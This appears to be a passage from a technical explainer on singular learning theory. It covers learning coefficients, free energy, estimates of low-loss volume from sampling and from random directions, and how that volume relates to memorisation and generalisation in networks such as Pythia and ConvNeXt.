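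If only one weight setting is best and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. Its radii are proportional to √ε, so with d weights its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Statisticians call such a model regular. Neural networks are singular, because many weight settings compute the best function and the loss stays flat along the directions that connect them. The region's extent along those directions doesn't shrink with ε, so λ can be far below d/2.

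### Two losses with two weights each

We can see the difference in two small models, each with two weights drawn uniformly from the square between −1 and 1. A linear model with two unrelated inputs has the loss w₁² + w₂² if both true weights are zero. A network with one input and one linear hidden unit computes w₁w₂x, and its loss is w₁²w₂² if the true slope is zero.

The loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε inside a circle of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε wherever the product w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε. That region is a cross along the two axes, and for ε < 1 its area within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 is 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)).

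| ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

Watanabe finds λ in general by changing coordinates until the loss is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)… and the prior volume element contains a factor u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…. A theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees that such coordinates exist. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) among the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates with that value. The loss w₁²w₂² is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁² + w₂², polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and the area element into r dr dφ, so k = 1 and h = 1 for r, which gives λ = 1 and m = 1.

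The linear network with 100 redundant hidden units is a more extreme case. It has 200 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 100. But the data determine only its slope, and λ is 1/2 no matter how many hidden units we add.

### Free energy and the distance from the prior

The negative logarithm of the evidence, −log Z, is also called the free energy. Under soft conditioning on n examples with β = 1, Watanabe's formula for it is

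−log Z = n × L₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where L₀ is the average training loss at the best weights. In a regular model λ is half the number of weights, which gives the term that statisticians have long used to penalise large models.

The formula also gives the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which grows like λ log n because the part of −log Z due to the remaining loss exceeds n × L₀ by only a bounded amount. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds about 2.3λ nats. If we ignore random variation in the data, going from 10,000 to a million examples raises the divergence from 8.5 to 13.1 nats for the loss w₁² + w₂² and from 2.6 to 4.5 nats for w₁²w₂². In the network with 100 redundant hidden units, a tenfold increase adds only 1.15 nats, spread over 200 weights, so its single-weight marginals can stay close to the prior even with a lot of data.

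With continuous weights, −log Z thus grows faster than it did in the discrete networks with labels from a teacher, where it stayed below a fixed limit, but slower than it did with random labels, where it grew in proportion to n. Continuous weights never match the true function exactly, and each new example narrows the posterior a little further. Example n adds about λ/n to −log Z, and Watanabe shows that this is also the average excess loss of the posterior's predictions on new data. With λ = 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the excess is 0.01 nats per example.

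*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) applies the same formula to a small ball around a single minimum, so that regions can be compared. Suppose region A has an average loss 0.001 nats lower than region B, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. With n examples, A's better fit raises its log posterior probability relative to B's by 0.001n nats, and its smaller volume lowers it by 10 log n. A therefore becomes more probable than B above about 117,000 examples. More data can move the posterior from a simple region to a more accurate one, even though the prior is unchanged.

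### Assumptions and finite data

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the weights lie in a bounded region. The loss must also be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Tanh networks usually satisfy this, but a ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover ReLU networks. Watanabe also needs a condition on how much the loss varies between examples. This condition holds whenever the network can represent the true distribution exactly, which is doubtful for photographs or text.

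A more practical objection is that λ describes the limit of small ε and large n, which real networks don't reach. Even for the loss w₁²w₂², the slope of log volume against log ε approaches its limit of 0.5 slowly. It is 0.41 at ε = 0.0001 and doesn't reach 0.49 until ε is about 10⁻⁴³.

Slightly curved directions cause a bigger problem. The loss w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂² is regular, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, however, w₂ can take any value in the square, so the low-loss region is a strip whose area shrinks like √ε, and the exponent measured there would be 1/2. With data sets of realistic size, a direction with tiny curvature has the same effect on the posterior as one with none.

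The constant c can also matter. If two regions have equal loss, but one has a λ lower by 5 and a constant smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, that region overtakes the other only after about 485 million examples. Nobody knows how large these constants are for deep networks.

### Testing estimates of the learning coefficient

The exact value of λ is rarely known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds it when the loss is a polynomial in two weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for small networks with analytic activations. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

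If volume grows like ε^λ, the excess loss t of a draw from the softly conditioned posterior has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives an estimate of λ. Lau and colleagues start a sampler at the trained weights and add a Gaussian pull towards them to keep the draws nearby. They set β = 1/log n because *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) shows that the average loss at this temperature matches the free energy for large n. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of Langevin Monte Carlo that computes each gradient from a small batch.

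Deep linear networks are the main test of learning coefficient estimates, because theorists have worked out the true values. Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed well with these values for networks of up to 100 million weights. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the true value is unknown, larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy.

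In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on generated weights whose own λ they could calculate. Earlier work compared each estimate with the lowest λ of any best-fitting weights, which is only a lower limit for a randomly chosen point. Plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at typical best-fitting points but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, where the most directions are flat. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, many of its runs diverged. A version that rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients worked over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated λ at typical points.

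No theorem explains why these samplers work. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. In a linear network with N weight matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is greater than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the accuracy of the local estimates as an open theoretical problem.

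The exact value of λ isn't known for language models, so estimates have to be checked another way. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check using Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. A larger λ means a smaller low-loss region, so the weights should have to be stored more precisely to stay inside it. To measure the required precision, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. In models of up to 6.9 billion weights, a straight line relating the estimated λ to the required precision explained 98 per cent of the variation over a wide range of training steps.

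This correlation is weaker support than it appears, because both quantities rise during training, and any two such quantities correlate. A rise of 0.5 nats is also far from the small-ε limit. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the temperature and may be systematically biased. They used a different temperature from the theoretically justified one, which didn't give stable results in their models.

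*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) reports a more basic problem in the Pythia model with a billion weights. With the usual Gaussian pull towards the trained weights, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the region around the trained network. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws followed the pull, and the data had almost no influence on them.

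Ji and colleagues instead varied one attention head or layer block at a time, and kept only draws that preserved the predictions. They also calculated what the estimate would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. A direction with curvature μ then contributes

½ × τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ),

where τ is the inverse temperature and r the width of the Gaussian. Steep directions count one half each, and flat ones count almost nothing. They compared the curvature of each component with the effect of removing it on a bracket-matching task, over 154 saved copies of the model. Changes in the two were moderately correlated (0.51), largely because of a trend that the whole model shared. Curvature, which doesn't need singular learning theory, may thus account for much of what the estimates measure in large models.

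### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume at a fixed threshold instead of taking the limit of small ε. They ask how likely a random draw from the initial weight distribution is to behave like a given trained network, which they call the anchor. Two networks count as alike if the average KL divergence between their predictions is below 0.01 nats. The region includes only weights connected to the anchor by a straight line that stays below this threshold.

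The estimator of Scherlis and Belrose picks a random direction from the anchor and finds the distance r to the region's edge by bisection. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d, so averaging r^d over random directions and multiplying by the same constant gives an unbiased estimate of the region's ordinary volume. For the prior volume, the estimator replaces r^d with an integral of the Gaussian density along each direction.

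An unbiased average can still be far too small in practice. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 along half the axes and 10 along the rest. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.4, so a typical sample gives a ratio of about 10¹⁴⁸. Nearly all the volume lies in directions too rare to find with any feasible number of samples.

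The estimate is very unlikely to be far above the true volume. It is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least 10^k times the true volume is at most 10^(−k). The estimates vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so an error of a few orders of magnitude is comparatively small, and Scherlis and Belrose treat the result as a high-confidence lower bound.

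Scherlis and Belrose raise the bound with importance sampling, which chooses flat directions more often and corrects for doing so. The correction keeps the estimator unbiased, so a larger result is almost certainly more accurate. To choose which directions to favour, they use the running average of each weight's squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already keeps, because weights with small gradients tend to be those that can move far. In a network of 4,810 weights, Adam's averages worked much better than the full matrix of second derivatives, which surprised them.

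For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 27 nats per weight. Some of those nats may come from the size of the weights rather than the precision they need. If training had tripled the typical size of a weight, the prior density at the anchor would be 4 nats per weight lower than at a typical initial draw. Posterior draws stay near the prior's shell when fitting the data takes few nats per weight, but gradient descent can move a network off that shell.

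The figure also covers only one region. Reordering the hidden units gives other regions where the network behaves the same way, and quite different weights may fit the text equally well. The evidence Z sums the volumes of all these regions, so it can be vastly larger than the volume around one network.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold ε, and the volume shrank roughly like ε^(d/2), as in a regular model. Estimates of λ for language models are much lower than d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the discrepancy comes from comparing predictions instead of losses, or from the Gaussian prior, which limits how much flat directions can contribute. The estimator may also be responsible. For the loss w₁² with a second, unused weight, the true area shrinks like √ε. But along any line that isn't exactly parallel to the unused axis, the distance to the edge shrinks like √ε, so an area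 estimate based on the squared distance shrinks like ε. A limited sample of directions therefore gives the exponent d/2 even when λ is smaller.

### Volume during training and memorisation

The estimated volume around Pythia fell rapidly at the start of training and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of this volume as the amount of information in the network, which should grow as the model learns.

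They then compared two versions of ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images while it learned to fit the ordinary training set. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary new images and on the poison images also diverged strongly. It ended with the smaller volume, whether they measured behaviour on new images or on the ordinary training images. The network that had to store exceptions thus needed more precisely tuned weights, consistent with the effect of noisy labels in discrete networks.

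These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they compare volumes around networks that training has already found, so they don't show that training chooses regions in proportion to volume. Scherlis and Belrose write that the simplest Bayesian version, in which training draws from the posterior, is "likely false for real-world neural networks". Reaching the posterior by random motion would take unrealistically long. Within a region, gradient descent also produces a distribution of weights with a different shape from the posterior. If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, a posterior dominated by the data is ten times narrower along the steeper direction. In the time gradient descent without noise shrinks the spread along the flatter direction by a factor of e, it shrinks the spread along the steeper one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

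They find a weaker version more plausible, in which volume determines how often training ends in each region but not where in the region it ends. For two sets of low-loss weights A and B, they write

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio),

where P is the probability that training ends in a set, and the density ratio measures how much training favours A beyond its volume. The weaker hypothesis requires the volume ratio to dominate. It clearly doesn't dominate in every case. Peleg and Hein's further training moved random fitting networks into a more accurate part of the fitting region that random draws seldom reach.

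### Regions that shrink as the data grow

Memorising networks occupy less volume than networks that generalise. But Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, show that when networks come from training sets of different sizes, the one with the largest region is not always the one that generalises best. They trained the same architecture on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images and measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on a chosen training set stays below 0.1.

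When loss was measured on the 60-image training set, the networks trained on only those images had the largest regions but reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy. Networks trained on all 60,000 images also fitted the 60 images and reached 97.7 per cent, but their regions were much smaller. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on little data misses the better networks because they occupy so little volume. Adding images to the training set removes the large, inaccurate regions, leaving the accurate ones as the largest.

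Adding mislabelled images instead of correct ones also led to smaller regions, even when only about 3 per cent of the data was mislabelled. Most small regions therefore generalise badly, and searching for them would not be a substitute for more data. For a fixed training set, larger regions usually went with better accuracy. Training with an optimiser designed to find flat regions led to larger regions and modestly better accuracy.

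On the image tasks, the farthest distance to the edge of the low-loss region followed a power law in the number of training images, over three orders of magnitude. For a fully connected network on MNIST the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as many images shortened the distance by about a third. In a space of 100,000 weights, shrinking every distance by that much would reduce the volume by some 18,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent was −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST and −0.34 for a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, so architectures that learned more from the same data lost volume more slowly.

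This power law differs from the one in Watanabe's theory, although both relate volume to the amount of data. On the image tasks, Fan and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.1 however many images they use, whereas the posterior's effective threshold falls like 1/n. As the amount of data grows, the training loss approaches the average loss on all possible data, so the volume below a fixed threshold should eventually stop shrinking.

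Fan and colleagues used 500 random directions without importance sampling, so their absolute volumes are far too low. Their comparisons are more reliable on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the differences were large and other measures of distance gave the same order. On two other tasks, classifying points in a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, networks trained on larger data sets sometimes had larger regions than the network trained on the smaller set, but the differences were no bigger than those between repeated runs. These cases don't refute the hypothesis about total volume because, as they point out, many small regions can together have more total volume than a large one.

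The arithmetic task also produced an exception to the link between memorising and small volume. Networks trained on this task can show "grokking", in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted the training set and then rises suddenly. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume fell steadily, even while test accuracy was still flat. The network that had learned the rule occupied a smaller region than the one that had only memorised the examples.
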